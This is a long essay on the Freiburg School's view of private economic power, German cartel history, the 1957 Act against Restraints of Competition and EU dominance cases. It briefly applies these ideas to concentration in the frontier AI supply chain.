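# Ordoliberal thinking about private power and concentration in frontier AI

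## Private power as a constitutional problem

Ordoliberalism is a German school of law and economics that treats private economic power as a danger to freedom and constitutional government, on a par with state power. Its founders, who worked at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s and 1940s, wanted the state to set and enforce general rules so that markets stay competitive and no firm, or group of firms, can impose terms that others cannot avoid. Their ideas influenced West German competition law after the Second World War, and legal scholars still debate how far they also shaped the competition law of the European Union. In the 2020s, several scholars have returned to the Freiburg writings to think about digital platforms and artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies now supply the chips, data centres and models that many others rely on.

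### The Freiburg School

The economist Walter Eucken (1891–1950) founded the Freiburg School with two lawyers, Franz Böhm (1895–1977) and Hans Großmann-Doerth (1894–1944). Freiburg taught law and economics in a single faculty, and Vanberg (2004), in *The Freiburg School*, thinks this helped the two disciplines combine. Eucken had held his chair since 1927. Böhm came from the economics ministry in Berlin, where he had dealt with cartels (agreements among competitors to fix prices or share out customers). Rahtz (2017), in *The Politics of Order*, traces the word "ordoliberalism" to a 1950 article by Hero Moeller, who took it from *ORDO*, the yearbook that Eucken and Böhm had founded in 1948.

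The timing of the Freiburg group's work owes a good deal to conditions in Germany. Cartels ran much of the country's industry, and most economists of the previous generation had seen this as the natural result of free markets. "Giants have been born from the freedom of competition," the economist Gustav Cohn declared in 1905, in a line that *Taming Giants* (Küsters and Oakes, 2021) quotes as typical of the period. The Freiburg group thought this view left out the role of law. German courts had upheld cartel contracts, while tariffs and patents had sheltered the firms that signed them. The group also drew a lesson from the Weimar Republic, the democracy that governed Germany from 1919 to 1933, which in their eyes had grown too weak to refuse any well-organised interest. The dictatorship that followed forced firms into cartels by decree. Böhm lost his right to teach in 1938 for speaking out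 against the regime's treatment of Jews.

In 1936 the three founders published a joint programme, "Our Task". They complained that followers of Gustav von Schmoller's Historical School had left German lawyers and economists without a principle for judging policy, and they proposed the economic constitution instead. Their view of private power helps explain why they needed such a principle.

### Government without a mandate

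Böhm set out the problem in a 1928 essay whose title translates as "The Problem of Private Power". Remington (2022), in *Ordoliberalism Revisited*, sees in the essay the influence of American progressives, who had warned that giant concentrations of economic power endangered political as well as economic freedom. Böhm kept developing the idea for another four decades, and the full argument uses some terms from his later writing.

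The ordoliberal argument starts from the reforms of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, which abolished feudal rank and gave everyone the same legal status. Böhm came to call the result a "private law society". In such a society no private person may command another, and people bind themselves only by agreement. Only the state has the right to command, and it must use that right under a constitution. When one firm or cartel controls something that everyone in a trade needs, its customers still sign contracts, but they have to accept its terms. It decides what they pay and whether they get supplies at all, and it can punish those who deal with outsiders. This makes it a kind of government, but nobody elected it, and the constitutional limits on public officials don't apply to it. Böhm, quoted by Remington, called a legal order that protects property and contract even in this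 situation "a commercial right of the fist".

In this view, a firm's size is at most a symptom of its power. Böhm later argued that economic power is essentially the ability of an inferior supplier to keep customers away from better alternatives. A very large firm has little power in this sense if its customers can easily leave, while a small firm that controls an indispensable part may have a lot.

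Großmann-Doerth approached the same problem through the example of standard contracts. He gave his inaugural lecture at Freiburg on 11 May 1933, and the Walter Eucken Institute records its subject as the "self-created law" of business and its relation to the law of the state. If every seller in a trade uses the same standard terms, a buyer who dislikes a clause cannot avoid it by going to another seller. The terms then work like a statute that the sellers have written for themselves, even though each sale looks like an agreement between two parties. According to Vanberg, Großmann-Doerth complained that businesses used such terms to restrain competition and the state did nothing to stop them. Eucken later asked how far rules of this kind were replacing statute law.

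Standard-form contracts don't prove that a seller has power, because sellers in fierce competition also use them to avoid negotiating every purchase. The test is whether a customer can find different terms elsewhere. Where he cannot, the old complaint applies fairly well to digital services. In the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's interview *From market failure to a question of democracy* (2026), the historian Anselm Küsters describes platforms that set rules, settle disputes through content moderation and collect fees that are something like taxes. He adds that they have behavioural power, which coal cartels lacked. An algorithm that picks the news people see or judges their creditworthiness can steer them without changing any price.

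### The economic constitution

If private power is a kind of government, the rules that let it grow are constitutional rules. The Freiburg group used the term "economic constitution" for the basic legal rules that decide what kind of economy a society has. Most of these rules are in ordinary law, such as company, patent, bankruptcy, tax and contract law. The group argued that together they amount to a choice, and that lawmakers should test each one against the basic decision for a competitive economy. Eucken complained that many countries failed to do this and passed company laws that encouraged concentration alongside cartel policies that discouraged it.

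The rules of the game limit freedom of contract. Citizens choose these rules together, so two players cannot agree between themselves to suspend them. Böhm expressed this with a Roman law maxim that private agreements cannot change public law. The parties to a cartel contract attempt such a change, because they use their freedom of contract to end everyone else's.

Other liberals disagreed. At a 1949 meeting of the Mont Pèlerin Society, a club of free-market scholars, Eucken clashed with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises over monopoly and what the state should do about it. Murray Rothbard, a strict follower of Mises, later gave the clearest statement of the case against Eucken's position. He saw a cartel as a voluntary contract among producers, as legitimate as any sale, and held that producers have as much right to pursue their own advantage as consumers do. Vanberg answers with the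 prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking a rule that all are better off keeping. Every producer wants to buy in competitive markets but sell in a protected one. If all producers get their wish, everyone ends up in a protectionist economy that nobody would have chosen. Only rules that bind everybody, enforced by a government, prevent this.

The answer is good if a society has in fact chosen competition. Böhm found that choice in the reforms that ended feudal privilege, but this is a generous reading, since abolishing guilds and ranks is quite different from banning cartels. The argument is stronger where a legislature has passed a competition statute.

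### Competition as a way of removing power

Economists usually praise competition for lowering costs and prices, but Böhm valued it first for taking power away, calling it "the most magnificent and most ingenious instrument of deprivation of power in history". A seller with several good rivals cannot dictate terms, because customers will leave, and no official has to judge whether the terms were fair. Competition removes power without transferring it to anyone, whereas a regulator who disciplines a monopolist ends up with some of the monopolist's power.

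Only competition on the merits does this, in which a firm wins customers by serving them better. The ordoliberals distinguished it from what they called prevention competition, in which a firm wins by blocking its rivals. *Antitrust Schools of Thought* (Stones, 2024) lists practices that Eucken considered suspect, including exclusive dealing, loyalty rebates and predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss until a competitor gives up. Early ordoliberals wrote little about how to tell a predatory price from a merely low one, and dealt more with the structure of markets than with the conduct of firms.

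Eucken's ideal was "complete competition", a market in which no participant has any power over the others. Vanberg observes that this is inconsistent with the rest of the theory, because it judges a market by its outcome while the school otherwise judges the rules. Later ordoliberals rejected the ideal as impossible in many markets and undesirable as a goal. It is hardest to achieve in industries where the fixed costs of taking part are enormous.

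### How economic and political order depend on each other

Eucken believed that changing either the economic or the political order also changes the other, which he called the interdependence of orders. Once private groups control markets, prices no longer reflect scarcity, and the state steps in to repair the damage. Each intervention gives the groups something new to lobby for, and the favours they win distort prices further. The state first encourages private economic power, Eucken wrote, and then "becomes partially dependent on it".

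Remington takes from Eucken the strong claim that concentrated market power has always allied itself with political power against freedom. The German record does not fully support that "always". Küsters and Oakes describe dominant firms that gave the Nazi regime organisational help and cartels that the regime found easy to take over, but they add that firms took part to very different degrees, and historians still dispute how much big business helped Hitler into office. The state ordered much of the later cartelisation. This evidence fits interdependence well, but it fits less well with the idea that private power comes first and captures the state. The economist Razeen Sally, whom Vanberg cites, argues that the ordoliberals overestimated how readily monopoly arises in the private sector and underestimated how often governments create it. Vanberg replies that Eucken and Böhm were well aware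 that governments create monopolies and repeatedly blamed patents and tariffs.

### Eucken's principles and the order of remedies

Eucken turned all this into a list of principles in his *Grundsätze der Wirtschaftspolitik* (Principles of Economic Policy), published posthumously in 1952. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (Wörsdörfer, 2023) sorts them into three groups: constituent principles, which set up a competitive order; regulating principles, which correct it where it goes wrong; and principles for the state.

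| Group | Principle | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent | Competitive price system | Every economic policy should first serve working competitive prices |
| Constituent | Stable money | Inflation and deflation make prices misleading |
| Constituent | Open markets | Neither the state nor private firms may shut newcomers out |
| Constituent | Private property | Owners decide for themselves, with competition to keep them in check |
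| Constituent | Freedom of contract | People may agree on anything except the end of competition |
| Constituent | Liability | Whoever takes the benefit must also bear the loss |
| Constituent | Constancy of policy | Rules should change seldom, so that people can plan |
| Constituent | Interdependence of the principles | Each works only together with the others |
| Regulating | Control of market power | A public office supervises monopolies that remain |
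| Regulating | Income policy | Taxation corrects the distribution that markets produce |
| Regulating | Correction of external costs | Firms pay for damage they would otherwise push onto others |
| Regulating | Abnormal supply reactions | The state steps in where a falling price raises supply, as when low wages force people to work longer |
| State | Limits on power groups | The state should dissolve organised interests or curb their functions |
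| State | Order before process | The state shapes the framework and leaves the play to the players |

The principles imply an order of remedies for private power, starting with prevention. Eucken wanted economic policy to act against the rise of power, not only its abuse. Remington reports two reasons for this. "Abuse" is vague enough for a good lawyer to dispute for years, and a firm that already has power can use its political influence in parliament to resist a government that waits. Prevention meant banning cartels outright and reforming the patent, tariff and company laws that encourage concentration. In the 1930s and 1940s it also meant breaking up large firms.

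Some monopolies are unavoidable, for instance where one network can supply a town more cheaply than two. Eucken adopted his student Leonhard Miksch's as-if rule for these cases, under which an independent monopoly office should make the firm behave as if it had competitors, with the same prices and pressure to cut costs. The rule is hard to apply because the office has to know what a competitive market would have produced when no such market exists.

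An owner who bears a venture's losses as well as its profits will take more care over it, and a firm that can pass its losses to the public has a privilege its rivals lack. Eucken therefore counted liability among the rules that set up a competitive order. The rule is in force before any harm occurs, but its practical effect depends on whether anyone can trace a particular harm to a particular firm.

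### A strong state with few tasks

All of these remedies need a state, and the ordoliberals wanted it to set general rules for the market (order policy, or *Ordnungspolitik*) rather than steer particular firms, prices or outcomes case by case (process policy, or *Prozesspolitik*). A ban on a poisonous ingredient that binds every manufacturer equally is compatible with a competitive order, even if it proves to be a mistake, but an instruction to one manufacturer about what to charge is not. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist close to the group, used almost the same example.

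The objection to process policy is mostly political. Wörsdörfer explains that case-by-case decisions, often made behind closed doors, give officials wide discretion and so give lobbyists a reason to seek favours. Böhm noticed that firms prefer a subsidy or a protective tariff to a secret cartel, because a firm that gets its advantage through a government programme escapes the stigma of cheating.

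This explains the often misunderstood phrase "strong state". Eucken thought that the modern state had become weaker as it grew, until it was "a plaything in the hands of interest groups". A strong state, in his sense, was one that could refuse to grant privileges, and he expected a state with few and well-defined powers to do this more easily than one with many. For the same reason, he preferred a monopoly office that answers to no ministry.

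Ordoliberals rely on government to protect competition, but they also see it as a main source of privilege, so someone must first reform politics through politics. Vanberg concedes that the founders had no worked-out answer to this problem, and Eucken died before he could extend his approach to the political constitution. Rahtz is more critical and reads the programme as an attempt to isolate the state's economic responsibilities from democratic pressure. Both readings have some merit, because an office that cartel lobbyists cannot reach is also hard for voters to reach. The Freiburg writers worry much more about the lobbyists.

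Not everyone called an ordoliberal held these views. Wilhelm Röpke and Alexander Rüstow, who left Germany in 1933, shared the hostility to monopoly but cared more about outcomes and the society around the market. Röpke wanted guaranteed market access for small and medium-sized firms, even at some loss of efficiency. Hayek, who put more trust in markets left to evolve, took a chair at Freiburg in 1962, and *ORDO* became, in Remington's account, largely a vehicle for his ideas. Stones shows that from the 1950s onwards ordoliberals, including Böhm, grew more relaxed about large firms, at about the same time as Chicago economists. The ordoliberal view of big business therefore depends on the period. The early Freiburg programme is the one with a distinctive claim about private power, so it is the one worth testing.

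### Frontier AI and the rival views

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, depend on a supply chain with four layers, and power can become concentrated at any of them. The first layer is specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, put these chips into data centres and rent out the computing power, or compute. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use that compute to train and run their models. The last layer is access to users through phones, browsers, search engines and office software, whose owners can decide which model people see first. Some firms work at several layers, and Google works at all four, so a lab may buy its compute from a company that also competes with it.

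Several schools of thought would handle this chain differently. In the efficiency approach, which Chicago scholars such as Robert Bork and Richard Posner made influential, the only test in competition law should be whether conduct harms consumers through price, quality, output or innovation. Believers in dynamic competition expect a better product to displace today's leader, so they give little weight to current market shares. Advocates of coordination for safety want rival labs to agree on common limits, including a slower pace, and fear that the competition Böhm admired pushes labs to cut corners on safety. Others favour public ownership, arguing that if a technology is bound to concentrate power, the public should hold it. Critics of the strong state doubt that a government powerful enough to discipline such firms would stay within its limits.

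Choosing between these views and the ordoliberal one requires asking three questions about each case. Who has power over whom, in Böhm's sense that the weaker side has no better alternative within reach? Is there evidence, beyond the existence of this power, that it harms safety or democracy? Does the ordoliberal remedy work better than the one offered by its strongest rival?

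## German cartels and the law of 1957

The Freiburg theory of private power grew out of Germany's experience with cartels. Germany had almost no cartels in the 1860s and about two thousand by 1930, and a few years later a dictatorship was using them to direct the economy. The ordoliberals believed that the cartels had helped make the dictatorship possible, a claim historians have argued over ever since. After the war, the ordoliberals pressed for a law to prevent a repetition, but the one West Germany passed in 1957 was a good deal weaker than they had wanted.

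### The courts and the growth of cartels

In the 1890s a group of wood-pulp makers in Saxony agreed to sell only through a joint office, because they thought price competition was ruining them. When one member sold pulp on its own, the association sued for the contractual penalty. The member argued that the agreement violated the freedom of trade guaranteed in the German trade code. On 4 February 1897 the Imperial Court, Germany's highest civil court, ruled for the association. The judges reasoned that when prices fall so low that a trade can no longer operate properly, an agreement to raise them may serve the public as well as the producers. They made an exception for cartels that aimed at a real monopoly or at exploiting consumers, but it had little effect. In 1925 the same court upheld a ruling that a business may lawfully obtain a monopoly even against the interests of the national economy.

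The 1897 ruling mattered because cartels are fragile. Each member does best by undercutting the others while they keep prices up, so a cartel needs a way to punish cheating. German cartels could now collect penalties through the courts, while American cartels could not, as Crane (2023) points out in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, because the US Supreme Court rejected the same "ruinous competition" argument that year. Böhm thought the German ruling important enough to write about it half a century later, in the first volume of *ORDO*.

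Crane cites a German historian's estimates of 4 cartel agreements in 1865, 300 in 1900, 600 in 1911, 1,000 in 1922 and 2,100 in 1930. Other counts are quite different. For 1925, one historian counts more than 1,500 in industry alone and another counts 3,000 altogether. The figures are best read as evidence of a steep upward trend. The government contributed directly to this growth during the First World War, when it went from tolerating cartels to enforcing their prices and quotas.

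By then, some cartels did much more than fix prices. The Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate sold the coal of nearly every mine in the Ruhr, so its members no longer dealt with buyers themselves. In the chemical industry, two cartels merged in 1925 into a single company, I.G. Farben.

The one attempt to control all this came in November 1923, at the height of the hyperinflation, when the government issued a decree against the abuse of economic power. Cartels remained legal, but a member could leave one for good cause, and the economics minister could ask a new Cartel Court to strike down an agreement that endangered the economy or the common good. Ministers rarely used their powers, and Crane thinks the decree, if anything, strengthened the cartels by explicitly recognizing them in statute. Böhm saw this firsthand from his post in the ministry. The ordoliberal distrust of laws that forbid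 only "abuse" owes much to those years.

### Compulsory cartels

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and on 15 July his government issued two measures on cartels. One let the economics minister cancel cartel agreements himself. The other let him create compulsory cartels and force outsiders into existing ones. Küsters and Oakes report 1,600 new cartel agreements under Nazi pressure between 1933 and 1936. That is hard to reconcile with Crane's series, which reaches only 2,500 by 1943, unless many older agreements lapsed or merged.

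In November 1936 a further decree made the cartels part of the state's administration. Official groups kept secret registers of every cartel, listing its members and their duties, and reported any plan that would affect a market. The cartels' sales offices and quota lists, which producers had set up to protect their profits, now served to allocate raw materials for rearmament.

Kronstein (1942) wrote in *The Dynamics of German Cartels and Patents II* that the Nazis could not have found themselves in a "happier situation". He had practised cartel law in Mannheim before joining the antitrust division of the US Justice Department, and many in Washington went further than he did. Senator Harley Kilgore, who led wartime hearings on cartels, believed that their money and influence had made the Nazi seizure of power possible. American occupation officials arrived in 1945 with the same conviction.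 Their Decartelization Branch had 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak. It achieved little apart from the break-up of I.G. Farben before it effectively closed in 1949, but its reports supplied much of the evidence for the later debate.

### Did big business put Hitler in power?

The best-known answer to whether big business paid for Hitler's rise is that it mostly did not. For *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985), the Yale historian Henry Ashby Turner used company archives and private papers, and found that the Nazi party had largely paid for itself before 1933. It charged admission to speeches, collected money in the streets, sold advertising space in its newspaper and sold brass knuckles to its stormtroopers. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books cites one meeting in the 1930 campaign that made a profit of 10,000 marks, about half of what the police thought an ordinary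 party needed for a whole campaign. Large firms gave the Nazis some money, but they gave to several parties at once, and most of their political money went to the Nazis' conservative opponents. An I.G. Farben executive later described the payments as insurance premiums. Turner found stronger support for Hitler among small businessmen, who felt trapped between the cartels and the trade unions.

Turner persuaded most historians, but Schönbach's *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists* (2024) argues that they are wrong, using company archives that were closed or only partly open to earlier researchers. Turner treated the leaders of the Ruhr mining association as a fringe group. Schönbach shows that several of them also ran the largest steel companies, and he claims that they financed Hitler and helped him into office between 1926 and 1933. His evidence that these men were important is solid.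 If he is also right about the money, the most tightly organised cartel in Germany backed Hitler early, which strengthens the ordoliberal case. But the claim concerns only one wing of heavy industry, and few historians have accepted it yet.

In *Betting on Hitler* (2008), Ferguson and Voth collected monthly share prices for 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange from April 1932 to May 1933. They counted a company as connected if a member of its management or supervisory board had given money to the Nazi Party, Hitler or Göring, or had supported them politically at an important moment, for example by signing the petition that asked President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor. They also included businessmen who attended a fundraising meeting on 20 February 1933, where Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank, raised three million Reichsmarks for the coming election. The 115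 connected companies made up more than half of the market's value.

Between 10 January and 10 March 1933 the shares of connected companies rose by 7.2 per cent on average and those of the others by 0.2 per cent. After allowing for size, dividends and Jewish ownership, Ferguson and Voth put the advantage at about 8 per cent. It was absent in the two months before Hitler took office. They tested the result by controlling for industry and for likely arms suppliers, comparing only similar companies, and leaving out the donors of 20 February and every other doubtful case. Under the strictest definition of a connection, the advantage was still 5.7 per cent. I.G. Farben gave 400,000 Reichsmarks in February, and the estimate implies that its connections added about 86 million to its market value.

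The study shows convincingly that investors expected the new government to reward its friends. It offers less evidence on whether those friends had brought the government to power, since many of the ties were only weeks old and the gains came after the appointment. Ferguson and Voth leave open how many of the connections proved profitable.

Their figures on size are more useful for the ordoliberal question. Of the 80 companies in the largest fifth by market value, 38 had Nazi connections, compared with 43 of the other 320. But the connected companies outside the top fifth gained slightly more, 8.5 per cent against 6.6. Political favour was worth having for firms of most sizes, though the biggest were better placed to seek it, or perhaps the party was more eager to court them.

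### What concentration changed after January 1933

Crane's *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020) accepts Turner's main finding and asks whether, whatever the industrialists wanted, the structure of German industry made it easier for Hitler to turn a shaky chancellorship into a dictatorship. In early 1933 the Nazis held three of eleven cabinet posts. Hindenburg commanded the army until his death in August 1934, and soldiers swore an oath to Hitler personally only after that. Crane suggests that Hitler had full control of industry before he had full control of the army.

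He describes five ways in which concentration helped the regime. The most important is a bargain in which a monopoly, which has large profits to protect, offers its resources and the government promises to keep its rivals out. It would be hard for a regime to make the same deal with hundreds of small competitors, because it could not guarantee profits to all of them and would have to suppress the many who objected. Second, big firms provided an organisation that the party didn't have. A US War Department study concluded that the Nazis would have been economically "helpless" without the firms' own bureaucracies. The head of I.G. Farben became National Deputy for Chemicals, and the chairman of the coal cartels' joint body ran the industry from the offices of the Ruhr syndicate. The third way was through the cartels themselves, with their quotas and price lists.

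The remaining two are weaker explanations of the takeover. Crane points to patent and technology agreements with foreign firms, such as I.G. Farben's with Standard Oil over synthetic rubber, but these bear on Germany's readiness for war. He also describes how large companies lost their internal checks, but his main examples, the reorganisation of I.G. Farben in 1937–38 and a special law for Krupp in 1943, come long after the dictatorship was complete.

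The first of two serious objections to the view that state control depended on private concentration is that the regime did not have to find cartels, because the law of July 1933 allowed it to create them. Officials produced 1,600 agreements in three years, which suggests that private concentration made control easier but was not necessary for it. This is partly right, but a compulsory cartel in a scattered trade needed staff, records and a habit of obedience, which the old cartels already had. Coal and chemicals came under central direction at once.

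The second objection is harder to answer. Germany is a single case, and we can't know what would have happened in 1933 if its economy had been less concentrated. Cartels were common across Western Europe between the wars, and *Monopoly Menace*, a history of European cartels from 1918 to 1957, describes a general turn against them only after 1945. Several of the countries that tolerated them stayed democratic until Germany invaded, so cartels alone don't bring down a democracy. In Germany, the economic crisis, mass unemployment and the conservative elites' hostility to the republic all did more than cartels to end it.

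The record therefore supports a limited version of the ordoliberal premise. Concentration made the economy quicker for Hitler to seize once he was in office, though no one can say how much time or resistance it saved him. So far as the evidence goes, it did not bring him to office. On this account, as the founders would have recognised, an organisation able to set terms for a whole industry was dangerous because it was useful to whoever controlled the state, whatever the politics of its owners, many of whom had disliked the Nazis. A law against bad conduct by its managers would not have changed that.

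Crane doubts that German history justifies much stricter competition law today, because most of the conduct that concentrated the Weimar economy would already be illegal. This is a fair warning against using 1933 to condemn every large company, but it is a weaker argument where firms become powerful by means that current law allows, such as growing on their own.

### The Freiburg memorandum

The ordoliberals were planning a new economic order while the regime was still in power. In 1942 the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer asked a group of Freiburg professors for a plan for Germany after the dictatorship. He was acting for the Confessing Church, the Protestant movement that resisted Nazi control of the churches. The professors finished the plan in 1943. Eucken wrote its annex on economic and social order with two fellow economists, Constantin von Dietze and Adolf Lampe. The work was dangerous,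 and the Gestapo arrested Dietze and Lampe after the failed attempt on Hitler's life in July 1944.

Think Ordo! (2026), in *Antifaschistische Wirtschaftspolitik (Freiburg's Version)*, a newsletter on ordoliberal ideas, quotes the annex's central claim that an economy based on individual responsibility is a protection against "unlimited, boundless" power. The annex reflects its writers' experience that political institutions had not been enough to protect against such power. Where the state decides who may produce what and who receives materials, people can keep their formal rights and still depend on an official's goodwill for their living.

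The annex therefore called for free markets and free prices wherever an industry was suited to them. The government would still set the rules of competition with complete precision and enforce them with complete strictness, so that concentrations of power could not form, while firms and households made the decisions. The annex applied the same reasoning to private monopolies and to central planning. A state that took over the cartels, even for good purposes, would have left the means of controlling industry in place for the next dictator. Röpke made the same objection to nationalising key industries after the war.

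### From the Josten draft to the Act

The American and British occupation authorities banned cartels in their zones in 1947. Ludwig Erhard, who directed economic policy in the two zones and later became West Germany's economics minister, wanted a German law to replace the ban. Paul Josten, who had run the cartel section of the old economics ministry, led a committee of experts that included Böhm. The committee delivered a draft law in July 1949.

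The Josten draft was close to the Freiburg programme. It would have prohibited cartels outright and allowed the authorities to break up companies whose power rested on concentration. It applied the as-if rule to unavoidable monopolies. Erhard's officials considered the draft too rigid, and industry was appalled. Erhard shelved it, and Eucken died the following spring.

The argument then lasted eight years. The Federation of German Industries, under its president Fritz Berg, wanted to return to the principle of 1923, under which cartels were legal and the state intervened only against abuse. Its members said that cartels stabilised industries in a slump and helped German firms against larger foreign rivals. Berg had influence with Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, whose party relied on business donations. A government bill of 1952 kept the prohibition in principle but did not pass before the 1953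 election. By 1955 the governing parties were openly divided. Böhm, now a Christian Democrat member of parliament, introduced a stricter bill than the government's, while Hermann Höcherl of the allied Bavarian party introduced one based on abuse control.

Parliament passed the Act against Restraints of Competition in July 1957, and it took effect on 1 January 1958. Its first section reversed the ruling of 1897 by making cartel agreements legally ineffective, so a cartel could no longer sue a member for breaking the agreement. A new Federal Cartel Office in Berlin enforced the Act. The office came under the economics ministry, although Eucken had wanted one that answered to no ministry.

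The law still let firms form cartels to agree on standard terms or rebates, coordinate exports or imports, rationalise production, or cut capacity in a declining industry, though some of these needed the cartel office's permission. The economics minister could authorise others for overriding reasons of the common good. Farming, transport, banking, insurance and the public utilities were wholly or partly outside the prohibition, and makers of branded goods could continue to fix retail prices. An ordoliberal would object most to the minister's power, because it was process policy and invited lobbying.

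The Act was weakest on single firms. The Cartel Office could act against a dominant company only after the company had abused its position, and it could not stop two companies from merging into a dominant one. They only had to report the merger if it gave them a market share of 20 per cent. The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse notes that Eucken had wanted his cartel authority to control mergers too. A law that forbids cartels but permits mergers gives firms a reason to merge. German industrial history should have made this gap obvious, because the chemical makers had moved from a cartel to a single company in 1925, when a cartel no longer suited them.

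In 1973 parliament amended the Act to let the Cartel Office prohibit mergers that would create or strengthen a dominant position. A firm with a market share of one third was presumed dominant. The amendment also ended price-fixing for branded goods, except books and other publications, and let the economics minister approve a prohibited merger if its benefits to the economy as a whole outweighed the harm to competition. The Treaty of Rome, which West Germany and five other countries had signed in March 1957, prohibited cartels and the abuse of a dominant position but, like the original Act, had no merger control.

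## EU case law on dominance from Continental Can to Intel

The Treaty of Rome covered dominant firms in one short article, which gave four examples of abuse, such as unfair prices, but defined neither "dominant" nor "abuse". The article was number 86 until 1999 and number 82 until 2009, and is now Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Court of Justice had to interpret both terms, and for more than thirty years it did so in language close to that of the Freiburg School. From 2005 the European Commission, which enforces the competition rules, tried to move the law towards the efficiency approach, and the Court partly followed.

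### Harm to the structure of a market

Continental Can, an American packaging company, owned 85.8 per cent of Schmalbach-Lubeca, a German maker of tins for meat and fish. In April 1970 its subsidiary Europemballage bought about 80 per cent of Thomassen & Drijver-Verblifa, a Dutch can maker. The Commission decided in December 1971 that the purchase was itself an abuse of dominance, because it practically eliminated competition in these products over a large part of the common market. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before the judges decide, pointed out that the Court had never before reviewed a decision under the treaty article on abuse of dominance (Roemer, 1972).

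In *Europemballage and Continental Can v Commission*, Continental's lawyers argued that the Treaty of Rome's article on abuse of dominance did not cover mergers. The six member states had given the authorities control over coal and steel mergers in the 1951 Coal and Steel Treaty, and the lawyers argued that they could easily have copied that power into the Treaty of Rome if they had wanted it there.

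The Court looked instead to the purpose of the treaty, which included a system of undistorted competition. It reasoned that a treaty barring firms from restraining competition by agreement could hardly allow a dominant firm to achieve the same result by buying its competitors. The article therefore covered practices that harm consumers indirectly, through "their impact on an effective competition structure". A dominant firm commits an abuse if it strengthens its position, by whatever means, until the only firms left are ones whose behaviour depends on it. The Commission need not prove that the firm used its market power to make the purchase.

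The Court nevertheless annulled the decision against Continental in February 1973, because the Commission had not shown that makers of other metal containers would find it hard to start making tins for meat and fish.

Böhm would have recognised the reasoning. A competitor whose behaviour depends on a stronger one is subject to private power, and the Court treated this dependence as harmful even if nobody had yet paid a higher price. The German Act of 1957 had allowed firms to merge into dominance, and the judgment partly closed this gap. Because the article applies only to firms that are already dominant, two medium-sized companies could still merge into a dominant one until the Community adopted a merger regulation in 1989. The older rule remains useful for deals too small for that regulation, and the Court confirmed in *Towercast* (2023) that national authorities may apply it to them.

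### Dominance, abuse and special responsibility

Hoffmann-La Roche, a Swiss drug company, was the leading producer of bulk vitamins. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Commission*, it gave rebates to 22 large buyers that bought all or most of their vitamins from it, at a fixed rate for some and a rising one for others. Many contracts also had an "English clause", which required a buyer who received a better offer from a competitor to tell Roche, and let the buyer accept it without losing the rebate only if Roche declined to match it. Roche thus learned what its rivals were charging. The European Commission fined Roche 300,000 units of account, the Community's bookkeeping currency, in its *Commission Decision of 9 June 1976*. The Court reduced the fine in February 1979 but upheld most of the decision.

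*Hoffmann-La Roche v Commission* contains the definitions of dominance and abuse that European courts still use. A dominant firm has the power to prevent effective competition by behaving, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, customers and consumers, a formula the Court had used a year earlier in *United Brands*. Such a firm may still face some competition, as long as it can act "largely in disregard" of it without harming itself. A very large market share is strong evidence of dominance, and a technological lead or a highly developed sales network is also evidence.

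Abuse is an "objective concept", so the firm need not have meant any harm. It consists of using methods that differ from those of normal competition to hold back the competition that remains in a market where the firm's presence has already weakened it. A loyalty rebate fitted this description because it paid the buyer to stop looking for other suppliers. *Hoffmann-La Roche* left firms free to give quantity rebates, which depend only on how much a customer buys.

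Both definitions have close parallels in Freiburg. Independence from customers and competitors is much the same as Böhm's private power, and the distinction between normal and other methods is his distinction between competition on the merits and prevention competition. The resemblance is clearest in German, the language of the case. The German judgment measures a firm's methods against competition based on the *Leistungen*, or performance, of those in the market, and Böhm's word for competition on the merits was *Leistungswettbewerb*. The English version of the formula lost this connection, as in the European Court of Justice's *L'Oreal v AMCK* (1980), for example, which has "the transactions of traders". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) have "the performance of economic operators", which is closer to the original.

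The tyre maker Michelin's Dutch subsidiary sold about 60 per cent of the replacement tyres for lorries and buses in the Netherlands. Between 1975 and 1980 it gave each dealer a discount for reaching a personal annual sales target, without asking for exclusivity. It did not put the targets or the scale of discounts in writing, so late in the year a dealer could not be sure how much discount he would lose by buying a few tyres from another maker. The Court held in 1983 that this uncertainty, together with the length of the target period and the gap in size between Michelin and its rivals, put dealers under pressure to stay loyal. *The Intel Judgment* (2017), a presentation on the history of rebate cases, places such targets in a third category, alongside quantity and loyalty rebates. Judges decide cases in this third category by looking at all the circumstances.

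In the same judgment the Court said that being dominant is not an offence, but gives a firm a special responsibility "not to allow its conduct to impair genuine undistorted competition". A discount that is lawful for a small tyre maker may therefore be unlawful for Michelin. This seems to conflict with the ordoliberal ideal of a society in which everyone has the same legal rights. An ordoliberal would answer that equal rights assume nobody can dictate terms, and that a dominant firm's customers have already lost this protection. But Eucken's warning about the word "abuse" also applies here, because a firm cannot easily tell in advance what its special responsibility forbids.

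British Airways paid British travel agents a higher commission if they sold more of its tickets than in the previous year. The higher rate applied to all their British Airways tickets, including those they would have sold anyway, so the last few sales could be worth a lot to an agent. Virgin Atlantic complained, and in 1999 the Commission fined British Airways 6.8 million euros. The airline replied that its rivals had been growing. British Airways' share of tickets sold through British agents had fallen from about 46 per cent in 1992 to under 40 per cent in 1998. The lower EU court thought that the rivals might have grown more without the scheme. In March 2007 the Court of Justice upheld the decision, repeating what it had said in *Continental Can* about the structure of competition. Its Advocate General, Juliane Kokott, had written that the article protects "competition itself (as an institution)"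 and not mainly the immediate interests of competitors or consumers.

Kokott's phrase is about as ordoliberal as EU law has ever been, but the case was a weak example of private power. British Airways had some power over travel agents because they could not do without its tickets. But power in Böhm's sense keeps customers from better alternatives, and more and more passengers were choosing other airlines.

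### The Commission turns to economics

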